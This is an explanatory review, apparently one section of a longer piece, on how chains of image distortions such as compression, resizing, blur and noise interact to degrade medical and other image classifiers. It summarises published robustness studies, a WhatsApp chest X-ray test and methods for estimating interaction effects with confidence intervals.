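In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) measured overlapping harm in two robot-control networks, which they ran in simulation with clean camera images, with each of six visual changes and with all 15 pairs of changes. One network, OpenVLA, failed in 85% of episodes with altered lighting and in 96% with an altered viewpoint, so the joint failure rate could not be their sum. For episodes with both changes, the researchers estimated with a statistical model that correcting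 the lighting alone would reduce the risk of failure by 4 percentage points and correcting the viewpoint alone would reduce it by 19. They estimated that correcting both would reduce it by 86 points, close to the measured reduction of 85.

A hospital could have the same problem when repairing an imaging chain. Better compression may appear not to help if the phone photograph is already bad enough to cause the error. The other robot network was sensitive mainly to blur, and the degradations' effects on it mostly added. An interaction found in one classifier may therefore be absent in another given the same images.

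### When one distortion hides or undoes another

Distortions can also interact in the image itself. In *Beyond Additive Composition*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) darkened 200 photographs and added artificial snow. They raised the strength of one distortion from 0.3 to 0.5 while holding the other at various levels. Extra darkening changed the pixels less when there was more snow, while extra snow changed them more when the picture was darker. This is probably because the snow covered parts of the scene that would otherwise have darkened, and white flakes stood out more against a dark background.

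Tang and colleagues also applied the subtraction baseline to whole images. They added the changes from haze alone and snow alone, and compared the total with the change from both. In the internal representation of an image-generating network, the prediction error was 33.0% as large as the actual change, and 35.7% as large in a second example with haze and rain. These figures come from only two example images with artificial weather, and the task was image restoration, not classification. But they show that the margin model's assumption of fixed, separate effects can fail before a classifier is involved.

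On the telehealth route, one step can hide the effect of another. A crop can remove a patch of glare from the corner of a phone photograph, so the glare no longer affects the classifier, however harmful it was when tested alone. Resizing can hide the effect of compression in a worse way, by averaging away a fracture line that compression would otherwise have removed. Because the line can only be lost once, the combined loss in accuracy is smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

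One distortion may also partly repair another. *Degraded Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2021) added random noise to pictures and then compressed them. In one example, JPEG 2000 compression removed enough noise to raise the picture's automatic quality score. The joint effect on quality ranged from nearly linear to highly nonlinear, depending on the pair of distortions. A higher quality score doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, because compression that removes noise can also remove a faint finding.

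A tester who records only flip rates can easily miss cancellation. Suppose brightening the images raises every pneumonia score by 0.6 and flips ten healthy patients to "pneumonia", while darkening them lowers every score by 0.6 and flips ten ill patients to "healthy". Adding the two counts predicts 20 flips when both changes are applied, but if applying both returns every score to its original value, no diagnoses flip.

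### Training on single distortions

Human ratings of pictures with more than one distortion date from at least 2012, when Jayaraman, Mittal and colleagues published *Objective Quality Assessment of Multiply Distorted Images*. In an early controlled test of classifiers, *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network that had learned to cope with distortions one at a time could also cope with unseen combinations of them. The test used handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces, but no medical images.

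Mason and colleagues trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six distortions, each at a fixed strength: a contrast change, blur, impulse noise (random pixels), inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl. They tested the networks on 160 chains of distortions that had not appeared in training: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 chains of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. The longer chains were a sample, since chains of six alone have 720 possible orders.

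The researchers compared three methods:

- Standard training used one network for all the images and minimised its classification errors.
- Contrastive training added a penalty to encourage invariance. The network had to produce similar internal representations for the same picture under different distortions, and dissimilar ones for different pictures.
- Modular training began with a network trained only on clean images, whose settings the researchers then froze. For each distortion they added a module, a small group of layers trained to turn the internal representation of a distorted image back into that of the clean one. For a chain, they applied the matching modules one after another.

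They chose where to insert each module by training it briefly at every possible position and keeping the position with the best accuracy on single distortions.

All three methods came close to clean accuracy on single distortions, but their accuracy fell as the chains of distortions became longer. Both main baselines predict nearly the same accuracy on chains as on single distortions, because each distortion alone caused almost no drop. The standard and contrastive networks were far above chance on pairs and did fairly well on chains of three, but they rarely beat chance on chains of five or six. Chance is about 2% for the 47 characters, 10% for the ten kinds of object and 0.3% for the 388 faces.

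Some of the longer chains may have left too little of the image to recognise. But lost information cannot explain all the failures, because neither the standard nor the contrastive networks reached clean accuracy on any pair, including pairs of distortions that lose no information, such as colour inversion and rotation. A developer who trains a medical classifier on single distortions could likewise see excellent results when testing them one at a time and poor results on chains.

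Contrastive training improved accuracy on chains only slightly. To find out why, Mason and colleagues gave each neuron near the network's output two scores between 0 and 1. Elemental invariance is high if the neuron responds similarly to clean and singly distorted images of its preferred category. Composition invariance is high if its response to the chain is close to its response to the clean images or to either set of singly distorted images. In their example, a neuron's responses were 1.000 to clean images, 0.998 after the contrast change, 0.955 after blur and 0.638 after both. Its elemental invariance was 1 − (1.000 − 0.955) = 0.955, and its composition invariance was 1 − (0.955 − 0.638) = 0.683.

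Composition invariance was strongly correlated with accuracy on chains of distortions, but elemental invariance generally was not, except under standard training on the object photographs. Invariance to single distortions therefore did not ensure robustness to their combinations. Contrastive training raised elemental invariance only slightly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what much greater invariance might achieve.

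The modular method had the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison, though contrastive training was marginally better on pairs of distortions applied to faces. This ranking is less certain than the gap between single distortions and chains. The researchers trained each method from three random starting points and chose the most instructive one for the main results. From another starting point, the modular method did substantially worse on faces, mainly because the modules ended up in different positions. Module position had a large effect on accuracy for chains but little effect for single distortions, so single-distortion accuracy was a poor guide for choosing the position.

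Mason and colleagues also tried repairing the image itself, with a separate network for each distortion. These repairs worked relatively poorly on chains of two or three distortions, largely because the results depended on the order of the repairs. On longer chains they often beat all the other methods, so at least some of those chains left usable information in the image.

Both repair methods require knowing which distortions an image has been through, and a hospital that receives a forwarded photograph usually won't know. The six distortions don't include cropping, resizing or lossy compression. The researchers left out shrinking the scene because the physical meaning depends on whether it comes before or after blurring. Blurring before shrinking represents a blurred object, such as a poor X-ray film, while blurring afterwards represents a blurred view of a sharp object, and the telehealth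 route can include both.

### Later work on combinations

Later results from *SpaceDG* (2026) are more encouraging about training. *SpaceDG* tested a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, on six realistic mixtures of degradations. The model's average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 62.4% after training on the project's degraded images. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the training carried over to combinations. However, each mixture had one main degradation, with the others at easier settings, so it was closer to a single distortion than Mason and colleagues' chains were. The training probably also taught the model to answer this type of question, which would account for part of the gain.

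*No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) describes software for smart glasses that handles unknown distortions by estimating which corruption is present, and how strong it is, at each of four stages (weather, blur, noise and digital processing). The software then applies the estimated chain to stored clean images and uses the degraded copies to adapt the glasses' model. The stages have 3, 5, 9 and 7 options, including "none", so 24 outputs can describe 945 chains. A similar estimator for medical images would need to recognise crops and repeated compression, and determine their order.

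Modular networks have also done well on other kinds of combinations. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), accuracy on new combinations of objects was 42.56% for a single network, 45.26% for an ordinary modular network and 49.90% for a modular network whose modules were set up with a better method. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and proposed a design that handled new combinations better with few extra parameters. Neither study tested chains of distortions, so both offer only indirect support for the modular method here.

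Many distortion tests still leave out combinations. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied 59 distortions from three collections to images one at a time, each at five strengths. Such results can supply the separate effects for a baseline that predicts the joint effect, but they can't show whether that prediction is right.

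### Estimating an interaction with a confidence interval

To estimate the interaction between two distortions, a tester needs four versions of each image: clean, with the first distortion, with the second, and with both in a stated order. Testing the reverse order requires a fifth version. The tester must also keep the result for each image, because the uncertainty of the estimate depends on how often errors in different versions occur on the same images.

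With the subtraction baseline, each result counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the interaction is the average of chain − first − second + clean across patients. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients with one image each. Accuracy is 0.95 on clean images, 0.90 and 0.88 after the single distortions, and 0.78 after the chain.

| The classifier's errors | Patients | Value for each |
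|---|---|---|
| No errors | 780 | 0 |
| All four versions | 50 | 0 |
| First distortion and chain | 30 | 0 |
| Second distortion and chain | 50 | 0 |
| Both single distortions and chain | 20 | +1 |
| Chain only | 70 | −1 |

The values add up to −50 and their average, the interaction, is −0.05, or five percentage points of extra harm. Their standard deviation is about 0.30. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. It runs from −0.068 to −0.032, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the extra harm.

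Using the same patients throughout makes the estimate much more precise. Four separate groups of 1,000 patients with the same accuracies would give a interval from about −0.09 to −0.01, despite requiring four times as many patients. Sensitivity is calculated only from ill patients. If their values varied as much as those in the table, 200 ill patients would give an interval extending about four percentage points either side of the estimate.

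Accuracy shows only the net effect of a corruption, so it can also hide changes in individual predictions that offset each other. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the same corruption could worsen originally correct predictions and slightly improve originally wrong ones. Both effects grew as the corruption got stronger, although the damage was larger.

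The multiplication baseline uses ratios of accuracies, so it has no simple value for each patient. The tester can instead use a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 patients at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculating the interaction. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If some patients have several images, the tester should draw patients with all their images, since the classifier tends to get images of the same person right or wrong together.

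Such an interval applies to one trained classifier at the exact distortion strengths tested. Becker and colleagues note that level 3 of "Gaussian blur" may differ considerably between software libraries, so a report should give the actual settings. If a distortion has a random element, such as noise or crop position, the tester should repeat it several times for each image. A claim about a training method also requires several trained networks, as the changing results of Mason and colleagues' modular method show.

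Testing many pairs makes false alarms likely. If 15 pairs have no true interactions and their results are independent, at least one 95% interval will exclude zero 54% of the time. Small samples also make it hard to rule out interactions. Sobolewski and colleagues collected 200 clean episodes and 100 for each altered condition. If we treat these as separate groups with failure rates near 50%, the interval for an interaction would extend about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect an interaction as large as the one between lighting and viewpoint, but not a five-point interaction that might matter in a clinic.

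## Results of tests with simulated distortions

Tests that simulate one distortion at a time provide the individual results needed for a baseline, and their error counts give some idea of how a combination might affect a classifier. A few researchers have combined distortions on medical images. Hung and colleagues shrank images and then compressed them, and Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, randomly applied up to five distortions to each image.

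### From everyday photographs to medical images

In 2016 Dodge and Karam tested how blur, noise, contrast changes, and JPEG and JPEG 2000 compression affect four classifiers of everyday photographs, and found blur and noise the most harmful. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 distortions, one at a time and at five strengths each, to a large set of labelled photographs. The distortions include JPEG compression and pixelation, but also snow and fog, which do not occur in radiographs. Other researchers have reused both its format and its settings. Chuah and colleagues, for example, took their noise and blur settings from its mildest levels.

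Early medical studies mostly looked at compression, including two that Hung and colleagues describe. In 2019, Zanjani and colleagues compressed images of lymph-node tissue with JPEG 2000, and their cancer detector performed well up to a certain level of compression. In 2021, Jo and colleagues trained mammogram classifiers on versions of a dataset with different compression ratios and reported that moderate ratios had no substantial effect. Maron and colleagues published a robustness benchmark for skin cancer classifiers the same year, and in 2023 the RoMIA framework covered chest radiographs altered by different machines, screen captures and compression. These studies used networks that are now several years old, so their figures are a poor guide to current classifiers.

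MedMNIST-C (2024) applied the ImageNet-C format to the MedMNIST collection, with distortions chosen to suit each kind of image. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) ran their own similar test on seven MedMNIST sets. They trained four small networks on only 50 images per class and tested them with noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and cutout (which blanks out a patch), each at three strengths. Averaged over all 15 conditions, their own network kept 92% of its performance on clean images, and another, ABMIL, kept 96%. Under one common adversarial attack, these two networks kept only 23% and 31%.

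The 92% looks far better than the result of Mouton and colleagues, whose ordinary network lost most of its accuracy on the distorted tissue images of MedMNIST-C. But the two tests used different networks, distortion strengths and measures, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The 92% is also an average over 15 conditions, so performance may have been very poor in a few of them. Comparing classifiers by the share of performance they retained favours those that start low. ABMIL retained the most, but its clean performance was weaker on most of the datasets.

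### Blur, resizing and compression

Lin and colleagues reported results for their scaphoid classifier at every distortion strength. They made 43 altered versions of their 640 test images, 295 of which show a fracture. They applied blur, noise, compression and contrast enhancement to the finished 240 × 240 crop of the bone, just before it entered the classifier. The table shows some of the results, with error counts calculated from the published rates.

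| Distortion | Accuracy | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Blur, σ = 1 pixel | 84.2% | 27 | 74 |
| Blur, σ = 3 pixels | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Resize to width 800 | 85.2% | 34 | 61 |
| Resize to width 400 | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
| JPEG, setting 50 | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG, setting 90 | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 6 | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
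| Contrast enhancement, setting 2 | 82.5% | 96 | 16 |

Here σ is the width of the blur, and a higher JPEG setting means stronger compression, the reverse of the usual quality scale.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of resizing. The abstract describes resolution as the dominant factor, while the discussion lists resizing among the distortions with a less pronounced effect. The results table supports the abstract. Shrinking the radiographs to a width of 400 pixels gave the lowest accuracy of all the versions, although only one more image was misclassified than with the strongest blur.

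Resizing seems milder when distortions are compared at the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score that falls as pixel values differ more from the originals. Lin and colleagues write that accuracy did not decline significantly until the PSNR fell below 30. But at a width of 800, where the average PSNR was still 30.8, the classifier already got 44 more images wrong than on the clean set. Resizing did less harm than blur at a similar PSNR, though part of that difference may be an artefact. The researchers cropped the bone after shrinking the radiograph, and rounding the edges of the crop to whole pixels could shift the picture slightly, which lowers the PSNR without removing any detail.

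Their text also reports higher accuracy under JPEG compression than their table does. In the text, accuracy is above 81% after a 90% reduction in file size, and 90% after a reduction of up to 70%. The table gives accuracies of 76.6% at a software setting of 90 and 86.1% at a setting of 70, and these settings are not measured reductions in file size. A reader who relied on the text's 90% accuracy figure would underestimate the errors by about four in every hundred images.

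The position of a distortion in the processing chain also affects these results. Lin and colleagues compressed the small crop, so no later shrinking could average out the errors. A messaging app compresses the whole radiograph, which would probably do less harm at the same JPEG quality than the table suggests. The resizing test already combined several steps. To simulate a low-resolution workflow, the researchers shrank the whole radiograph, cropped the bone from it and scaled the crop to 240 pixels, so the test does not isolate the effect of shrinking.

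Lin and colleagues' screenshot results suggest that resolution accounts for most of the damage in that chain too. A screenshot at 900 × 1,050 pixels gave 86.3%, close to the 86.7% for a plain resize to a width of 1,000. They suggest zooming in until the viewer shows the image at 100% before taking the screenshot. The rest of the hand won't fit on the screen at that zoom, but the classifier needs only the scaphoid.

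To test cropping, they moved the box around the bone. Accuracy was 89.5% when the box's centre moved by up to 10% of its length in each direction, and 86.4% when it moved by up to 20%. Each figure is an average over eight shifted versions of every image. Some of the larger shifts cut off part of the scaphoid. Where the missing part contained the fracture, the distortion no longer preserved the label, so it is a little unfair to count the result as a classifier error.

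### Noise and contrast

*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) tests a classifier trained to detect four signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The smallest are microaneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that are often only a few pixels wide. The researchers ran one trained model on altered photographs from two collections, DDR (225 test images) and TJDR (113). The table gives the AUC, averaged over the four signs.

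| Distortion | DDR | TJDR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.892 |
| 30% darker | 0.822 | 0.894 |
| 30% less contrast | 0.809 | 0.880 |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 0.780 | 0.866 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.750 | 0.834 |
| Sensor noise, standard deviation 8 | 0.703 | 0.539 |

Noise of 8 grey levels out of 255 brought the classifier close to guessing on TJDR. For microaneurysms the AUC dropped from 0.905 to 0.452. Only 37 of the TJDR images contain microaneurysms, so that figure is imprecise, but the AUCs for the other three signs also fell by about 0.31 to 0.33.

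Alghamdi and colleagues point out that the model never saw added noise in training, where they had left out noise and blur because both can hide microaneurysms. The lack of noise in training can't be the whole explanation, since the model had never seen added blur either and performed fairly well on it. Their preprocessing may have contributed. It crops the photograph and then applies contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which raises the contrast in each small region of an image. The researchers added the noise before this step, so CLAHE could have amplified it along with the lesions. Testing the same noise with and without CLAHE would show whether it did, but they did not report such a test. If CLAHE did amplify the noise, this single-distortion test measured an interaction between the noise and the preprocessing.

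The difference between the collections matters at least as much to anyone using such results. With the same model and noise, the average AUC fell by 0.115 on DDR and 0.353 on TJDR. One reason could be that the DDR average had less room to fall, because the AUC for microaneurysms was only 0.589 on clean DDR images. But the losses also differed for haemorrhages, which the model found about equally well in both collections. Their AUC fell by 0.120 on DDR and 0.320 on TJDR. A developer who had tested only DDR would have badly underestimated the loss on TJDR.

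Noise also reduced the scaphoid classifier's accuracy, though coloured noise reduced it less than grey noise. At a standard deviation of 4, accuracy fell to 84.2% with grey noise and 88.9% with coloured noise. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because all the training images were grey. Another possible explanation is that the network roughly averages the red, green and blue copies of the image. Coloured noise differs between the copies, so averaging would reduce its standard deviation from 4 to 4/√3, or about 2.3. This fits well with the grey noise results, where accuracy was 89.1% at a standard deviation of 2 and 86.9% at 3.

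Changing the contrast of a whole image usually had little effect. It barely affected the retinal classifier, and Chuah and colleagues found the same with their pneumonia classifiers, even when they raised the contrast by a factor of 3.3. The contrast enhancement CLAHE, however, made the scaphoid classifier miss many fractures. The retinal classifier receives only images processed with CLAHE and works well because its developers trained it on such images. Whether CLAHE harms a classifier therefore depends on the training images. A hospital that switches on contrast enhancement in its viewing software could make a classifier trained on unenhanced images less accurate.

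### False alarms and missed disease

Heavy distortion of the scaphoid images mostly produced false alarms. At a width of 400 pixels, the classifier missed 25 fractures, one fewer than on the clean images, but it flagged 155 of the 345 healthy wrists, which lowered specificity from 93% to 55%. Chuah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pneumonia. As they distorted more of the test images, their ordinary classifiers still detected most of the ill patients, but a larger share of the flagged patients were healthy. Hung and colleagues report that strong JPEG compression made their chest X-ray classifier more likely to predict "COVID-19".

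This is not a general law. Contrast enhancement had the opposite effect, and JPEG compression changed direction as it got stronger:

| JPEG setting | None | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fractures | 26 | 34 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 26 |
| False alarms | 25 | 21 | 23 | 30 | 35 | 124 |

Up to setting 70, compression mainly made the classifier miss more fractures. At setting 90, misses had returned to their original number, but false alarms had increased fivefold. One possible reason is that moderate compression smooths away faint fracture lines, while very strong compression leaves block edges that resemble them. Lin and colleagues did not investigate this. Someone who tested only setting 90 would warn a clinic about false alarms but would not discover that the classifier misses twice the original number of fractures at setting 50.

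When distortions are combined, the direction of the errors each one causes matters. Lin and colleagues did not test a resize to a width of 800 together with compression at setting 50, for which the subtraction baseline predicts an accuracy of 80.0%. Separately, the resize added 36 false alarms and 8 misses, while the compression added 5 false alarms and 28 misses. If resizing tends to raise the fracture score and compression tends to lower it, the two effects will partly cancel and accuracy will be above 80%. If each instead destroys different evidence, accuracy could be lower. The published accuracies are not enough to tell which happens without testing the pair.

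### How well image similarity predicts harm

A simple measure of image quality that predicted a classifier's performance would save a lot of testing. Lin and colleagues pooled 18,560 distorted images and sorted them into 25 groups by SSIM (structural similarity to the clean image). Accuracy rose almost linearly with a group's average SSIM. They conclude that such scores can predict a classifier's performance under various distortions.

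SSIM tracked accuracy across the pooled images, which excluded the contrast-enhanced ones, but it did not do so reliably from one distortion to another. Images shrunk to a width of 1,400 pixels had an average SSIM of 0.875 and an accuracy of 89.4%, while images with the strongest blur had nearly the same SSIM, 0.867, but an accuracy of only 72.0%. Chuah and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch in chest X-rays. Blur changed their images less than contrast enhancement did, with an SSIM of 0.827 compared with 0.632, yet blur was the distortion that caused serious errors.

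A fracture line or a faint shadow takes up a small part of an image, but SSIM averages over the whole image. A distortion that removes fine lines everywhere can therefore score well even when it removes the line needed for a diagnosis. Within a single type of distortion, SSIM still usually ranks the strengths correctly.

### Models that answer questions or outline lesions

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent tests, covering eight kinds of medical image and 40 distortions. Of these distortions, 28 imitate faults of a particular kind of scan, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT. Each distortion was applied on its own, at five strengths matched by SSIM, a measure of image similarity. The tests used five vision-language models and two segmentation models, which outline an organ or a lesion, but no ordinary classifiers.

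The effect of distortion depended heavily on the task. When vision-language models had to mark the location of a finding with a box, distortion reduced the success rate of the medical model MedGemma from 65.4% to 22.3%. Compression artefacts were the most harmful distortion on this task, lowering success by 32.9 percentage points, while noise lowered it by 32.6. Scores for captions written by the same kinds of model hardly changed, but the study scored captions by counting the words they shared with a reference caption. A caption can keep most of its words and still get the diagnosis wrong, so this is weak evidence of robustness.

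MedGemma lost 3.1 points on question answering, the closest of these tasks to classification. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, started with the highest accuracy, 67.0%, and lost 36.1 points. That loss is hard to reconcile with the study's breakdown by distortion, in which the most damaging distortions, two kinds of blur, lowered scores by only about 8 points. Gemini's loss alone would add more than 7 points to an average over five models. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result is weak evidence about general-purpose models, and newer ones have since appeared.

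Pixelation, which amounts to shrinking an image and enlarging it again without smoothing, was the most harmful general distortion for the segmentation models. Cui and colleagues stress that 9 of the 15 worst distortions were specific to medical images, and argue that general benchmarks may underestimate the risk. But these tests used only 19 distortions, so the worst 15 include all but four of them. The argument is still reasonable, since ImageNet-C contains nothing like the streaks from a metal implant. For images sent through telehealth, however, the relevant distortions in this study are the ordinary ones, compression and pixelation, and each seriously reduced performance in at least one task.

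### Shrinking and compressing the same image

Tests that chain several distortions on medical images are much rarer. Chuah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on multiple distortions was very limited, and that they knew of no study in which different images received different combinations. Hung and colleagues later tested resizing followed by compression, a sequence that images undergo in telehealth.

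The researchers' classifier sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. It labelled 93.63% of 1,761 unaltered test images correctly. The researchers then compressed the images with JPEG or JPEG 2000 at a range of ratios, either at full size or after shrinking them to 256 × 256 pixels. At full size, JPEG compression at an average ratio of 28 already led to many false reports of COVID-19, while JPEG 2000 did better even at a ratio of 46. For the shrunken images, accuracy stayed close to the original level at a ratio of 39 with JPEG and 46 with JPEG 2000, but fell at higher ratios.

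The images were shrunk to 256 pixels, which is also the classifier's input size, so the classifier's own software applies the same reduction to images that arrive at full size. Both sets of images therefore went through a resize and a compression, in different orders, and the result does not show that two distortions do less harm than one. In the notation used earlier, Hung and colleagues compared J(R(x)) with R(J(x)) at similar file sizes. Shrinking first did less harm because the file no longer held detail that the classifier would discard. Their example image measured 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so shrinking it left one pixel in 16. If the compression ratio of 43 refers to the full-size original, JPEG had to compress the shrunken image by a factor of only 2.7, whereas the version compressed at full size needed a factor of 29 from JPEG alone.

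A clinic therefore needs to know the classifier's input size to benefit from shrinking images first. The result does not support shrinking images below that size. If a clinic sent 256-pixel images to a classifier with a 1,024-pixel input, the classifier would permanently lose detail, and the smaller files might not be worth that loss.

The bias towards COVID-19 may have come from the training images. Most of the classifier's COVID-19 images came from a public collection gathered from many repositories, hospitals and doctors, while another collection supplied images for pneumonia detection. If the COVID-19 images had on average been compressed more, the network could have learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of COVID-19. Hung and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why damaging the images biased the classifier towards that answer. If so, the same chain of distortions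 might bias a classifier trained on other images towards a different answer.

Their second classifier looks for tumours in brain MRI scans, and it labelled 95.53% of 179 test scans correctly. Moderate compression still did little harm, but shrinking the scans first brought no benefit, which contradicts the paper's overall claim that the combination is better than compression alone in both cases. Hung and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how much the images had been compressed before the test. A simpler explanation may be that the tumour scans came from the BraTS collection, whose slices are normally 240 × 240 pixels, so resizing them to 256 would not have removed anything. Each of the 179 scans also accounts for more than half a percentage point of accuracy, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

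Hung and colleagues describe both sets of original test images as slightly compressed, without visible loss. The accuracies of 93.63% and 95.53% were therefore measured on images that had already been compressed once, and every later JPEG save was at least the second. As the rounding examples showed, a first save can increase or reduce the damage done by the second.

Hung and colleagues compared the small and full-size images by file size rather than compressing both at the same JPEG quality, so their study does not measure the interaction between image size and compression.

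### Several distortions at random

Chuah and colleagues used five distortions: noise, higher contrast, blur, rotation by up to 90 degrees either way, and tilt. Each test image had a 50% chance of receiving each one, so on average one image in 32 receives none, one in 32 receives all five, and about 81% receive at least two. They drew 200 such test sets and averaged the results.

They did this with two collections of images. The first, PneumoniaMNIST, contains chest X-rays of children, reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. If such an image covers a chest 200 mm wide, each pixel is about 7 mm across. The second contains breast ultrasound images, which they resized to 500 × 500 pixels and sorted into those with and without a tumour. For each collection, they used ten network designs and trained each design twice, once on clean images and once on a mixture. Half the images in the mixture were clean and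 the other half had one distortion each, with each type of distortion appearing in 10% of the mixture.

The networks trained on the mixture had lower error rates on the combined distortions, by 9.86 percentage points for the chest X-rays and 5.15 points for the ultrasound images. They correctly classified about 62 more of the 624 test X-rays and about 8 more of the 156 test ultrasound images. The reported p-value for the X-rays, 0.000977, is 1 in 1,024, the smallest value this test can give for ten networks, so all ten designs must have improved. The value for ultrasound, 0.00684, is 7 in 1,024, which implies that one or two of the designs got slightly worse. Chuah and colleagues think the smaller gain on ultrasound may be due to the larger networks and the much smaller training set of 545 images.

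This finding and the poor results of Mason and colleagues on long chains can both hold, because the two studies made different comparisons. Chuah and colleagues compared networks trained with and without distorted images, while Mason and colleagues compared the same networks on single distortions and on chains. Training on single distortions may improve a network's performance on combinations but still leave it much worse on combinations than on single distortions.

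The random design covers many combinations with little computation, and it resembles a clinic where images arrive by different routes. But it gives only one average for all combinations. If blur followed by noise severely reduced performance and the other pairs were harmless, the average would not show it. The researchers also do not report the order in which they applied the distortions. They acknowledge as a limitation that they used only one setting for each distortion, apart from random angles for rotation and tilt.

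The five distortions do not include cropping, resizing or compression. Some of the settings are also unrealistic for images sent through telehealth. The noise had a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels out of 255, more than twice the level at which the retinal classifier failed, and people would rarely submit a chest X-ray turned on its side. The 28-pixel images had lost almost all their fine detail before the test began, so a distortion that mainly removes fine detail, such as mild compression, might appear to have little effect on them but still reduce accuracy on full-size images.

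### Training on distorted images

The gain on combined distortions is the best direct evidence in these studies that training on distorted images can help a medical classifier handle more than one distortion at once. Chuah and colleagues also tested single distortions by replacing 20% to 100% of the training X-rays with distorted versions, one type at a time. Replacing 20% gave most of the benefit. The networks' accuracy then hardly changed however many of the test images were distorted, and they did about as well on clean images as they had without distorted training images, when their error rate was 15.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell noticeably only when they replaced 80% or more of the training images.

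The researchers trained another set of networks on adversarially altered images, which helped against noise and contrast changes but not against rotation, tilt or blur. Penalising fragile predictions, as Mouton and colleagues did, reduced accuracy on clean images. When the developer knows which distortions to expect, adding them to the training images seems safer than either method. The MedMNIST comparison described earlier supports this for resizing.

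The method developers use to fine-tune a model, or adapt it to a new task, can also affect robustness. Cui and colleagues compared several methods on their segmentation models, measuring the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion reduced the overlap by 0.025 on average when developers updated the whole model, and by 0.048 when they used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small number of added weights. Whether the same holds for classifiers is an open question, and worth testing because LoRA is popular.

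It is less certain how well such training works on other distortions. Chuah and colleagues tested their networks on the same distortions, at the same settings, as in training. The tests included new combinations of these distortions, but no stronger blur or unfamiliar kind of compression. Lin and colleagues consider it impractical to add every possible kind of noise to the training images. Their results suggest starting with blur, grey noise and contrast enhancement, which they recommend as targets for training, but they did not train a classifier that way.

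Training also cannot teach a network to see signs of disease that a distortion has erased. Alghamdi and colleagues kept noise and blur out of their training images because these can hide the lesions they wanted to find. If a distortion erases a microaneurysm and the image keeps its original label, the network learns to report a lesion it can only guess at from other features, such as larger lesions that often occur alongside. This may even raise its accuracy on a test set where these features also occur together, while making it less reliable for a patient whose only sign of disease has been erased. Chains of distortions make the problem worse, because two distortions that each leave a lesion faintly visible may remove it together. A developer who trains on combinations would need to check that a competent reader can still make the diagnosis after the whole chain, not only after each step.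 For future work, Alghamdi and colleagues suggest adding noise only at levels that keep microaneurysms visible.

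## Results with messaging apps and phone photographs

A tester can send images through a real channel, such as a messaging app or a phone camera, and run the classifier on the results instead of simulating distortions. The distortions then have their true order and strengths, and they occur together as often as they do in practice. In a dim room, for instance, a phone needs a longer exposure and amplifies its sensor's signal, so the photograph tends to be both blurred and noisy. A simulation that draws blur and noise independently will produce too few images with both.

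Simulations can also apply degradations in the wrong order. CheXphoto, the collection of chest X-ray photographs that Phillips and colleagues released in 2020, includes simulated photographs in which software adds glare, then moiré, and finally tilt. With a real camera, tilt comes before moiré, because moiré forms only when the tilted image of the screen reaches the sensor.

When images are sent through a real channel, such as a messaging app, the tester usually has only the versions from before and after. Two versions are too few to estimate how the degradations interact, and the tester cannot turn off an app's resizing while keeping its compression. If the classifier fails, the test does not show which step caused the failure.

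### Chest X-rays sent through WhatsApp

Antony and colleagues sent 6,562 chest X-rays through WhatsApp, 4,812 from patients with COVID-19 and 1,750 normal. They sent the images to one phone number, a minute apart, and used the time stamps to match each received image to its original. The collection shrank from 6.7 GB to 351 MB, or from about 1 MB to 53 KB per image. The originals were already JPEGs, so if WhatsApp saved them as JPEGs again, they had been saved in that format at least twice.

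The researchers then ran eight networks for detecting COVID-19 on both versions of every image.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR-Small | 4.36% |
| COVIDNet-CXR3-B | 4.49% |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-C | 4.60% |
| VGG-19 | 4.82% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 6.28% |
| XceptionNet | 7.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.50% |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-B | 11.71% |

All eight networks received the same images, so the differences in their results come from the networks and not from WhatsApp. Even two versions of the same design, CXR4-B and CXR4-C, had very different flip rates.

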